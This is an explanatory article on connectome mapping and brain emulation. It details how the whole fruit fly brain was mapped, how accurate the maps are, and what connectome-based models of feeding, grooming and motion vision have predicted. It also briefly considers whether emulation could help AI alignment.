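# Connectomics and brain simulation: what work linked to whole-brain emulation has produced, and whether it helps AI alignment

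## What are a connectome and a whole-brain emulation?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model that produces the same outputs as a whole brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Complete connectomes exist for a few small animals. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any brain, although many researchers have built simpler models.

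Neurons are cells that signal electrically. A typical neuron collects inputs on its branches. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a brief pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter. This chemical crosses a tiny gap and makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and change how groups of neurons respond. Some neurons also pass current directly to their neighbours through pores called gap junctions.

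The first connectome, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, appeared in 1986. It took a decade, much of which researchers spent tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). The largest by number of neurons covers over 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on it at Google, say that a map of the human brain is not yet possible (2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The approximate neuron counts below show why. They leave out the fly's nerve cord and come from a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*).

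| Animal | Neurons | Compared with the fruit fly |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 1/470 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.7 times |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 times |
| Human | 86 billion | 610,000 times |

Brain volume grows faster than the number of neurons. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but more than 10,000 times the volume, and a microscope has to image all of it.

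### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory closely enough to run the old software, without modelling the electronics inside the chips. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them.

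A footnote in the roadmap gives stricter definitions. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes a model whose output function gives the right outputs but whose internal states change by a quite different rule.

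Taken literally, the definition is too strict. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. No model could match a brain that behaved this way output for output. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model only does things the original brain might have done.

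Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, repeat the diarist's opinions, and do well on material like the diary. But a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none.

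People in the field use the terms more loosely. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, quotes him calling them brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. That usage is closer to the 2008 definition, which only requires a simulation to match outputs.

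Whether emulation is feasible depends on the "chosen level of detail". In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a cut-off below which the details make no functional difference at larger scales. Computers have such a cut-off because their logic does not depend on the exact current in each wire, but predicting a turbulent fluid requires modelling even its smallest eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants placed the cut-off between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track ion channels and the concentrations of chemicals within each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues, writing 17 years later, still treat the necessary level of detail as an open question for experiment.

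Another hypothesis in the roadmap is that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. They would need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and the brain's behaviour would follow from these.

### The minimum for an emulation

To decide when a model deserves the name, Zanichelli and colleagues propose a baseline, the "minimal brain emulation". As their website lists the requirements, the model must:

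- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its connections from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit without internal geometry that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold;
- run at the timescale of spikes, which is a matter of milliseconds.

The threshold for a "whole brain" is 90% of the neurons in the report's main text, but 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on its website. More importantly, a model can meet the baseline and still resemble the brain poorly. The report treats faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured by comparing a model's predictions with the living animal.

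The website's list omits plasticity (the lasting change in synapses by which brains learn) and neuromodulation, although the report rates existing models on both. A model that never learned anything could therefore satisfy the list. Schons, who led the project behind the report, argues in his own essay that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and similar modulatory systems, and certain cells other than neurons. He adds that no existing model has all of these. "Simulation" is the safer word for a model until someone shows that it works for the same reasons as the brain it copies.

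### Recording, mapping and running

According to the 2008 roadmap, whole-brain emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan as a software model, and run the model. Zanichelli and colleagues instead divide the work into recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure, and running a model with a body and surroundings to act in. Recording has become a separate capability because a scan of dead tissue has so far not been enough to show how its neurons behave.

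Researchers record neural activity with electrodes or microscopes. Electrodes detect individual spikes but sample few cells. Microscopes, used with fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active, cover many more cells but usually too slowly to separate one spike from the next. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch how the others respond. These data help modellers set the properties of each simulated neuron and test the finished model. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm, for minutes or hours at a time, and usually in animals that cannot move freely.

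Mapping a connectome destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers who want both activity and wiring from the same animal must therefore record the activity first, and datasets that combine the two are very rare.

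Models of small brains are easy to run. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has. With the simplest possible neurons, a mouse brain would need about 20 of today's graphics processors and a human brain about 20,000. The 20,000 processors would spend most of their time moving data. Even for the worm, though, modellers lack the biological data to set the model's parameters.

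### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, lists what a modeller still has to supply: how readily each type of neuron fires, how strong a synapse is per contact, how fast cells integrate their inputs, and how fast plasticity runs. Modellers often adjust these values until the model performs a chosen task. The model's success is then weaker evidence about the wiring than it looks, because it may be partly due to the adjustment.

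The most obvious gap in a connectome is the strength of each connection. Two neurons joined by ten synapses probably influence each other more than two joined by one, but the count is only a rough guide. A synapse's effect also depends on its receptors and on the receiving cell's ion channels, and electron microscopy shows very little of either. It can even be unclear whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, so only a measurement of function can show what a given connection does.

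Neuromodulators can strengthen some connections and leave others idle, so one wiring diagram contains several possible circuits, and the animal's chemical state helps determine which one is active. Many of these signals also bypass synapses. Neuropeptides, for example, are small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. Other kinds of data can fill in part of what the wiring diagram leaves out. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines the worm's anatomy with gene expression and receptor chemistry to give a draft map of these "wireless" connections.

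A connectome shows one brain at the moment of death. The number and size of its synapses presumably reflect some of what the animal had learned, but the connectome doesn't show the rules by which experience changed them. Without those rules, an emulated animal would be unable to form new memories.

The gaps in a connectome can make it a poor predictor of neural activity. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms, recorded the responses of the others, and found that they agreed poorly with the predictions of a model based on the wiring. Some pairs of neurons that should barely have affected each other, based on the wiring, showed large responses. Beiran reports a similar theoretical result in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks with identical connections but different neuron and synapse properties.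 When one network is trained to reproduce the activity of the other, the shared connectome is often not enough to determine what the network does, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove much of the ambiguity.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the measured wiring, left the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses adjustable, and trained it on a visual task that involves detecting motion. The trained models predicted activity that experimenters had measured in real flies. So wiring and a good guess about a circuit's purpose can together predict much of its activity. But Liu notes that two groups of these models did the task almost equally well while differing in which direction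 of motion one type of neuron preferred. Recordings from real flies are needed to tell which group is right.

### Why people concerned with AI risk took an interest

The 2008 roadmap begins by giving reasons for emulation that range from neuroscience to "digital immortality", but AI risk is not among them. Two of the ideas there are still relevant to it. First, a successful emulation of an individual would keep most of that person's memories and skills, and so presumably their values. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. Whoever trains a system from scratch has to get those values into it, whereas an emulated person would start with human values. Second, software can be copied, so a society that trusted a particular person's judgement could run as many copies of that person as the work required.

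This reasoning depends on emulation in the strict sense. A model that only matched a trusted person's recorded behaviour would be like the model trained on the diary. It would be reliable where the record is rich but unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where trust would matter most. Even a faithful emulation would have the original person's faults, and if it could learn, it would keep changing in circumstances no human has lived through.

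The other difficulty is timing. Schons writes that he came to the subject mainly because he hoped to limit the risks from advanced AI by passing human thought and behaviour directly into AI models. AI is developing so fast that he is now less sure this would work, and he expects a human emulation to take decades. What has the research produced so far, and can any of it help to align AI if advanced AI arrives before an emulation?

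## How was the whole fruit fly brain mapped, and how good is the map?

The most complete results so far are for the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of fly laboratories, professional tracers and volunteers, published a connectome of a whole adult brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how several groups built the map in stages and released their data for others to build on. The images came out in 2018, the synapse data in 2021 and the finished map in 2024.

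### From one brain to a block of images

In *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018) describe how they prepared the brain of a seven-day-old female fly. They soaked it in heavy metals, which make cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. They then set it in resin and cut it with a diamond knife into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick.

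Each slice measured about 0.75 by 0.35 millimetres, far too large for a single picture at 4 nanometres per pixel. Cameras took about 3,000 pictures per slice on average, and a motorised stage moved the slice between shots. A commercial stage needs about four seconds per move. Zheng and colleagues built one that needed at most 50 milliseconds, and with faster cameras as well, they could image a whole slice in less than seven minutes. The dataset, FAFB (full adult fly brain), has about 21 million pictures and takes up 106 terabytes. The team failed to image 12 of the slices and had to leave out about 3% of the pictures.

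Software then stitched the pictures of each slice together and lined the slices up, which is hard because cutting and handling distort them. The FlyWire group later redid the alignment with a neural network that predicts how far each point in one slice has shifted relative to the neighbouring slice. The original imaging had also swapped left and right. Members of the consortium discovered this when they looked at which cells connect to the "asymmetric body", a structure that differs between the two sides of the brain. The published labels now give the correct side, but the pictures are still mirror images.

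The FlyWire group segmented the images with a neural network that marks the boundaries between cells. Other software then joined the fragments that seemed to belong to the same neuron. Google's team, which worked on two of the other fly maps, uses flood-filling networks instead. Januszewski and Jain describe these as starting from a single pixel and finding all the other pixels that belong to the same object. Boundary detection is the older method and needs less computing power.

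### Correcting the tracing

Both methods sometimes fuse pieces of different neurons or cut a branch off the neuron it belongs to. People correct these errors in an online viewer that shows the slices and the traced neurons in three dimensions.

FlyWire opened its data to fly researchers soon after it began in 2019. Members of more than 50 laboratories joined, and at first they mostly corrected the neurons they were studying. Professional teams at Princeton and Cambridge later made most of the remaining corrections. Their members practised on an average of more than 200 cells each before they could edit the real map. Volunteers recruited from the top players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons, also helped.

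The proofreaders concentrated on the "backbones" of neurons, the main branches that contain structural fibres called microtubules. They mostly left the thin "twigs" alone, although these carry most of the synapses where a neuron receives input. The professional proofreaders started with every fragment of the central brain that contained a cell nucleus, then moved on to other fragments with at least 100 synapses, and finally checked any smaller fragment that shared at least 15 synapses with a single partner.

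The 2024 version includes 3,013,513 edits. At an average of 79 seconds each, that comes to about 33 years of full-time work. Dorkenwald and colleagues call this a rough estimate, because they timed only some of the tasks.

### Adding synapses, transmitters and cell types

Buhmann and colleagues had already searched the FAFB images for synapses. They trained a network to decide whether each point in the images lies on the receiving side of a synapse and, if so, where the sending side is. Their training examples were 1,965 synapses in three tiny cubes of tissue, all from the same region of the brain. The processing that followed explains why reported totals differ so much:

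- The network proposed about 244 million synapses.
- About 130 million remained after Dorkenwald and colleagues removed duplicates, low-scoring candidates and any that did not lie on traced fragments.
- About 58 million of these have their receiving end on a proofread neuron.
- About 54.5 million have both ends on proofread neurons. This is the total usually rounded to 50 million.

The synapse count also depends on how a synapse is defined. In flies, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites, and FlyWire counts each pair as a separate synapse. The neuron count has also changed. A June 2023 preprint by Dorkenwald and colleagues gives 127,978. Most of the neurons missing from that version were photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

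Eckstein and colleagues trained another network to identify which of six neurotransmitters a neuron releases from the appearance of its synapses. It was right for 87% of individual synapses, and for 94% of neurons when the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses were combined. If that rate held across the brain, about 8,000 neurons would have the wrong label. Some of these errors would do little harm to a simple model, because modellers usually treat acetylcholine as excitatory and both GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. A GABA neuron mislabelled as glutamate would therefore still have the right sign. The method also assumes that each neuron releases only one of the six, which is known to be untrue of some fly neurons.

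*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) sorted 96% of the neurons into 8,453 cell types, based on their shapes, their connections and earlier research. Researchers can use these types to match a neuron in the map with the cells that other laboratories have studied in living flies.

### The other fly maps

FlyWire is one of four large maps of the adult fly.

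| Map | Coverage | Neurons | Imaging | Proofreading (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | About half of a female brain | 25,000 | Milled surface, 8 nm | 50 |
| FlyWire, 2024 | Whole female brain | 139,255 | Slices, 40 nm | 33 |
| BANC, June 2026 | Female brain and nerve cord | About 160,000 | Slices, 45 nm | 39 |
| Male, September 2026 | Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | Milled surface, 8 nm | 44 |

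Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) published the hemibrain in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. An ion beam repeatedly shaved a thin layer off the tissue, and an electron microscope imaged each freshly exposed surface. The method is slow and expensive, but it suits flies because the branches of their neurons are typically only about 0.2 micrometres wide (*En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics*). A branch that runs parallel to the cut appears in only about five slices of 40 nanometres, but in about 25 images when the beam removes 8 nanometres at a time. Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that better software has since made up for this difference, and they report similar accuracy for the two maps.

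Researchers used the hemibrain to propose thousands of new cell types, and it became a standard reference, but it left out most of the visual system and a lower region of the brain that handles taste and touch. FlyWire added both, along with the other half of the brain. Researchers could then trace complete paths from the sense organs to the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. However, FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so it does not include the nerve cord.

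Researchers had already mapped nerve cords, but from different flies than the brain, so they had matched only a minority of the neurons that run between the two. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) solved this problem by mapping both in one female fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes how the team cut 7,010 slices and 155 proofreaders then worked on the map for about three and a half years. The team accounted for about 1,300 descending neurons, which run from brain to cord, and 1,850 ascending neurons, which run from cord to brain. It also identified most of the cell types that link the nervous system to muscles, sense organs and internal organs.

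BANC is less complete than FlyWire in two respects. It lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system, and only 18% of its detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides, compared with about 42% in FlyWire.

The male map also joins the brain and nerve cord, and it is the first map of a male brain. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, ran seven ion-beam microscopes for 13 months and segmented the images with flood-filling networks. Their software found 312 million receiving sites, and about 40% of the links have both ends on proofread neurons, which gives the 125 million connections that Google reports. That is more than twice FlyWire's total, although the male map has only a fifth more neurons. The nerve cord accounts for some of the difference, but the finer imaging and a different synapse detector probably account for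 more. Comparing totals between maps is therefore a poor way to estimate how many more synapses one animal had than another.

With maps of a male and a female brain, researchers could compare the sexes across the whole brain. The final version of the paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), lists 8,069 cell types that look the same in both sexes and 138 that differ. Another 289 occur only in the male and 71 only in the female.

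### How far two flies agree

Each map describes one animal, so its value depends on how much flies resemble one another. Schlegel and colleagues compared the hemibrain with the left and right halves of the FlyWire brain, which gave them three half-brains from two females. They estimate that 99% of the hemibrain's neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire.

The cell types replicated less well. Of the 5,235 types the hemibrain team had proposed based on shape, Schlegel and colleagues easily found 56%, and found another 13% after merging or splitting them. They could not find the remaining 32%, partly because the hemibrain cuts off neurons at its edges. But they think most of the missing types reflected quirks of one animal, which experts could not recognise as such with only one half-brain to study.

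They therefore propose a stricter definition, in which a cell type is a group of neurons that each resemble a group in another brain more than they resemble any other neuron in their own. Types defined this way seem stable, since Berg and colleagues revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons when they matched the male connectome to FlyWire.

Schlegel and colleagues compared connections by adding up all the synapses between each pair of cell types. They found that 53% of the connections in the hemibrain also appear in FlyWire. The two halves of the FlyWire brain share only about 60% of their connections, so most of the disagreement between the two maps cannot be due to differences between individuals.

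Most of the differences between the hemibrain and FlyWire maps involve weak connections. A connection with one synapse in the hemibrain has a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of the FlyWire brain, and a 16% chance of appearing in both halves. A connection with more than ten synapses reappears more than 90% of the time. These strong connections make up 16% of all connections but contain about 79% of the synapses.

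Even when a connection is present in both animals, its number of synapses can vary a lot. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain have 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of them have fewer than 13. In one extreme case, a descending neuron on the right side of the FlyWire brain receives 34 synapses from a cell type that makes none onto the neuron's counterparts on the left or in the hemibrain.

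To estimate how much of the variation between the left and right halves of FlyWire is error, Schlegel and colleagues simulated how missed and false synapses would change a known wiring diagram. About 65% of the variation fell within the range that such errors would produce. They conclude that differences of 30% or less in the size of a connection may be entirely due to technical error.

Some differences are certainly biological. The mushroom body, where flies store memories of odours, has about 2,600 principal neurons (Kenyon cells) on each side of the FlyWire brain but 1,917 in the hemibrain. The FlyWire brain has almost twice as many of one type of Kenyon cell. Each of these cells receives input from about six odour channels instead of nine, and the balance of excitation and inhibition stays about the same, so the brain seems to compensate for the extra cells. Poor larval nutrition may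 have contributed to the difference, because a lack of protein at that stage can increase the number of these neurons.

The strong connections are thus a good guide to a typical fly. Emulating a particular fly, including what it had learned, would be harder because it would probably depend on weak connections and the mushroom body. These vary between individuals, so one fly's map cannot be used to correct another's.

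### Errors that remain

Dorkenwald and colleagues had experts proofread 826 randomly chosen neurons a second time. The earlier tracing scored 99.2% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly added volume. This is good evidence that the neurons' backbones are right, but weaker evidence about their twigs, which are thin and add little volume.

Only 44.7% of the receiving sites in FlyWire lie on proofread neurons. Most of the others are on twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. Raising the figure to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 additional fragments, so Dorkenwald and colleagues expect progress to come from better imaging and software.

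A rough calculation shows why the map is still useful. Suppose each synapse has a 42% chance of being in the map, independently of the others. A connection with one synapse would then be missing 58% of the time, but a connection with ten would be missing entirely less than once in 200 cases. The real chance of missing a connection is higher, because synapses on the same lost twig disappear together. Still, Dorkenwald and colleagues say that the map includes nearly all connections with more than nine synapses. It does underestimate how many synapses those connections have.

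The opposite error, recording a synapse that does not exist, is less common. To guard against it, Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore any connection of fewer than five synapses between two neurons. This reduces the number of connections from about 15 million to 2.7 million. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, Buhmann and colleagues put the accuracy of the remaining connections at about 95%. Dorkenwald and colleagues call the threshold reasonable but arbitrary, and admit it probably removes real connections too.

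The errors are also spread unevenly. The synapse detector was trained on a single region and performs worse on some cell types, especially sensory neurons, some of which have unusually dark axons in the images that make their synapses harder to see. On the left side, the lamina had partly torn away from the rest of the visual system, so the tracing there is less reliable. A model that takes input through the fly's senses therefore relies on some of the least accurate parts of the map.

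### What the images do not show

FlyWire and the hemibrain include only chemical synapses, because gap junctions are too small to identify reliably at the resolution of their images. The worm's connectome does include gap junctions.

Neuropeptides are another gap. The six transmitters in FlyWire and the two that BANC adds, tyramine and histamine, are all small molecules rather than neuropeptides. The BANC team matched many hormone-releasing cells with the neuropeptides they produce and the organs these act on, but a diagram of synapses cannot show every neuron that responds to a neuropeptide.

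The number of synapses in a connection is also an uncertain guide to its effect. In some fly neurons, an inhibitory synapse can pass ten times as much current as an excitatory one at the same voltage, so a model that weights all synapses equally may badly misjudge the balance between excitation and inhibition. The whole neuron may also be the wrong unit to model, because parts of large neurons like CT1 can work almost independently. CT1, a visual neuron, is the best-connected cell in the FlyWire brain and sends output to 6,399 others. Because FlyWire records the position of every synapse, modellers could divide such a cell into compartments, but most treat it as a single point.

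About 13% of the cell bodies in the images belong to glia and other cells that are not neurons, which the finished map mostly leaves out. FlyWire's proofreaders have corrected only a few of the star-shaped glia that lie among the synapses, and Dorkenwald and colleagues say they could correct more if enough researchers asked.

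## What have researchers learned from the fly map?

Researchers mostly use the fly map to predict what particular neurons do, then check the predictions in living flies. They make these predictions by following connections through the map or by building models that turn the wiring into a working network. The map leaves out some properties of the neurons, and the two best-known models, both from 2024, fill them in differently. One covers the whole brain and gives every neuron the same simple properties, while the other covers part of the visual system and adjusts the properties until the network can detect motion.

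### A whole-brain model with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled all 127,400 neurons in an early release of the FlyWire map. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. Two equations describe it:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

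dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input it receives, also in mV. The voltage moves towards V_rest + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, while the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds an amount w to the g of every neuron that the firing neuron connects to.

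The map determines w, which is the number of synapses in the connection times 0.275 mV, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Shiu and colleagues use the usual signs for acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate. They count dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons as excitatory, but acknowledge that the model represents these poorly.

The 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding motor neuron, MN9, to about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's other values come from earlier recordings and models.

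How much input makes a resting neuron fire? It has to rise by 7 mV, and 7 divided by 0.275 is about 25.5, so 26 excitatory synapses might seem to be enough. But the input fades before the voltage can catch up with it. For a single burst of input of total size w, the equations give

v − V_rest = (w/3)(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

with t in milliseconds. This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at only 0.157w. A peak of 7 mV therefore takes about 162 synapses at once, for example from 17 neurons with ten synapses each. Repeated input is more effective because it accumulates. If the sending neurons fire at 100 Hz, about 51 synapses can bring the average voltage to the threshold.

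### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment, so experimenters can see when it is active. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side made MN9 fire more strongly on the opposite side, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food. Between 45 and 455 neurons responded, depending on the strength of the stimulus. Shiu and colleagues then tested the model with randomly shuffled connection weights. With stimulation at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every run with the real weights, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

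The largest test covered 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which light switched on one cell type at a time, watched whether the proboscis moved, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Proboscis extended | No extension |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. A model that always predicted no movement would have been right for 92, or 87%, so the ten correct predictions of movement are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

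Some of the model's predictions were new. Earlier work suggested that Ir94e neurons, taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies. In the model they suppressed MN9, though not as completely as bitter-sensing neurons did. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate each type of neuron in real flies as they tasted sugar. Activating either type made the flies less likely to respond to a weak sugar solution, but only the bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response to a strong one.

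The model also did well at predicting which neurons a fly needs to respond to water. Shiu and colleagues silenced six cell types that the model predicted were necessary, and five of them mattered. Of five types that it predicted were unnecessary, one mattered.

Grooming is a more independent test, because the model's free parameter was fitted to feeding. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons in them are active. Earlier experiments had identified four types of neuron that pass the signal on, and all four responded in the model. One of them, aBN1, receives 103 synapses from a group of antennal neurons called JO-CE and 78 from another called JO-F, so both groups might be expected to activate it. In the model, only JO-CE activated it strongly, and imaging in live flies gave the same result. JO-F neurons also excite three inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1, which may explain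 the difference. When these inhibitory neurons were silenced in the model, JO-F did activate aBN1. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

The model's often-quoted accuracy of 91% is the share of its 164 predictions that agreed with the results of these experiments. Most of those predictions come from the test of 106 cell types, where "no movement" was usually the right answer. Without that test, the accuracy is 84%. Neither figure measures how much of the fly's brain activity or behaviour the model reproduces, and Shiu and colleagues say its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

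Changing the free parameter had little effect on accuracy, which was 85% with the value 30% lower and 88% with it 30% higher. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate among the 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

The model's mistakes also help show what it is missing. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't activate MN9 in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by switching off another inhibitory neuron. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also fails on Usnea, another cell type involved in feeding. Blocking an enzyme that processes neuropeptides in Usnea had the same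 effect on flies as silencing the cells, so Usnea probably depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

### A visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the first stages of the fly's visual system, where many neurons do not spike. Their model neurons release transmitter in proportion to how far their voltage is above a threshold. The lenses of a fly's eye form a regular grid, and each lens has a column of neurons behind it, wired much like the others. The researchers therefore combined several partial maps into one standard circuit and repeated it across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections.

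The wiring determined which neurons connect and through how many synapses, and data on transmitters and receptors determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 unknown numbers. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) breaks them down into 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, one for each connected pair of cell types (counting the type CT1 as two). Without the map, Lappalainen and colleagues would have had to estimate more than a million numbers.

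Researchers found values for the fly network's unknown parameters by training it on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. The task was to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small decoder network turned the activity of the model's output neurons into an estimate. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so it had to rely on the fly network to detect motion. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce the error in the estimates, without using any recordings from flies. The researchers repeated the training 50 times and obtained 50 models with different parameters.

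They then compared the models with 26 published studies. Many visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter (ON) or to light getting darker (OFF). Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the models' median prediction was right for all of them. The best single model was right for 30. The models also reproduced the behaviour of T4 and T5, the first neurons in the pathway to respond to motion in a particular direction, and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding into them have no such preference.

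Lappalainen and colleagues also tried removing parts of the recipe:

- With the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the models still predicted ON and OFF preferences well, but did poorly on direction.
- With training but only a list of which cell types connect, they predicted activity poorly.
- With training, the connections between individual neurons and their signs, but no synapse counts, they could predict which cells respond to direction but not which direction each cell prefers.
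- With the cell types lumped into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups, they did about as badly as with random parameters.

Much of the ON and OFF pattern therefore follows from the wiring and its signs, while direction also depends on training and on finer detail. The method probably works better because each fly neuron connects to only a small share of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks whose true activity they knew. When they used the connections but not their strengths, predicted activity correlated with true activity at 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections, but at only 0.38 in networks with 80%.

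The 50 models do not agree on everything. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that none of them gets the direction preferences of every T4 and T5 subtype right at once. The study used the best model but had to replace the parameters of one subtype with those from the second-best.

Dhawan tested the models on stationary brightness gradients that make real flies turn as if the picture were moving. Three of the 50 models responded as flies do when the gradients ran one way, and a different three did when they ran the other way. Many of the models reproduced another illusion, in which a moving pattern seems to reverse direction when its light and dark parts swap. But ordinary image-processing networks that Dhawan trained on the same task without any fly wiring also reproduced it, so the connectome may have contributed little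 to this success.

### Circuits found with the map

In their review, Kyllmann and Keesey distinguish discoveries in which the hypothesis came from the map from those in which the map only added context to experimental results. One of their best examples of the first kind concerns Dm3, a type of neuron in the optic lobe. Its fibres had seemed randomly scattered, but sorting the cells by their connections gave three subtypes, each with fibres running along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the cells' connections with three other cell types to predict that they respond to the orientation of edges and help the fly see shapes. Recordings from live flies later confirmed the predicted function.

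Another example is a switch between two visual pathways, LC10a and LC10c, that carry information about objects the size of a fly. Neurons called TuTuA1 receive input from LC10a and inhibit LC10c. TuTuA2 neurons do the reverse, so whichever pathway is more active can suppress the other. The map also showed connections between this circuit and neurons that control aggression, which suggested that a fly's internal state could flip the switch. Experimenters then found that aggression triggered with light depends on the circuit.

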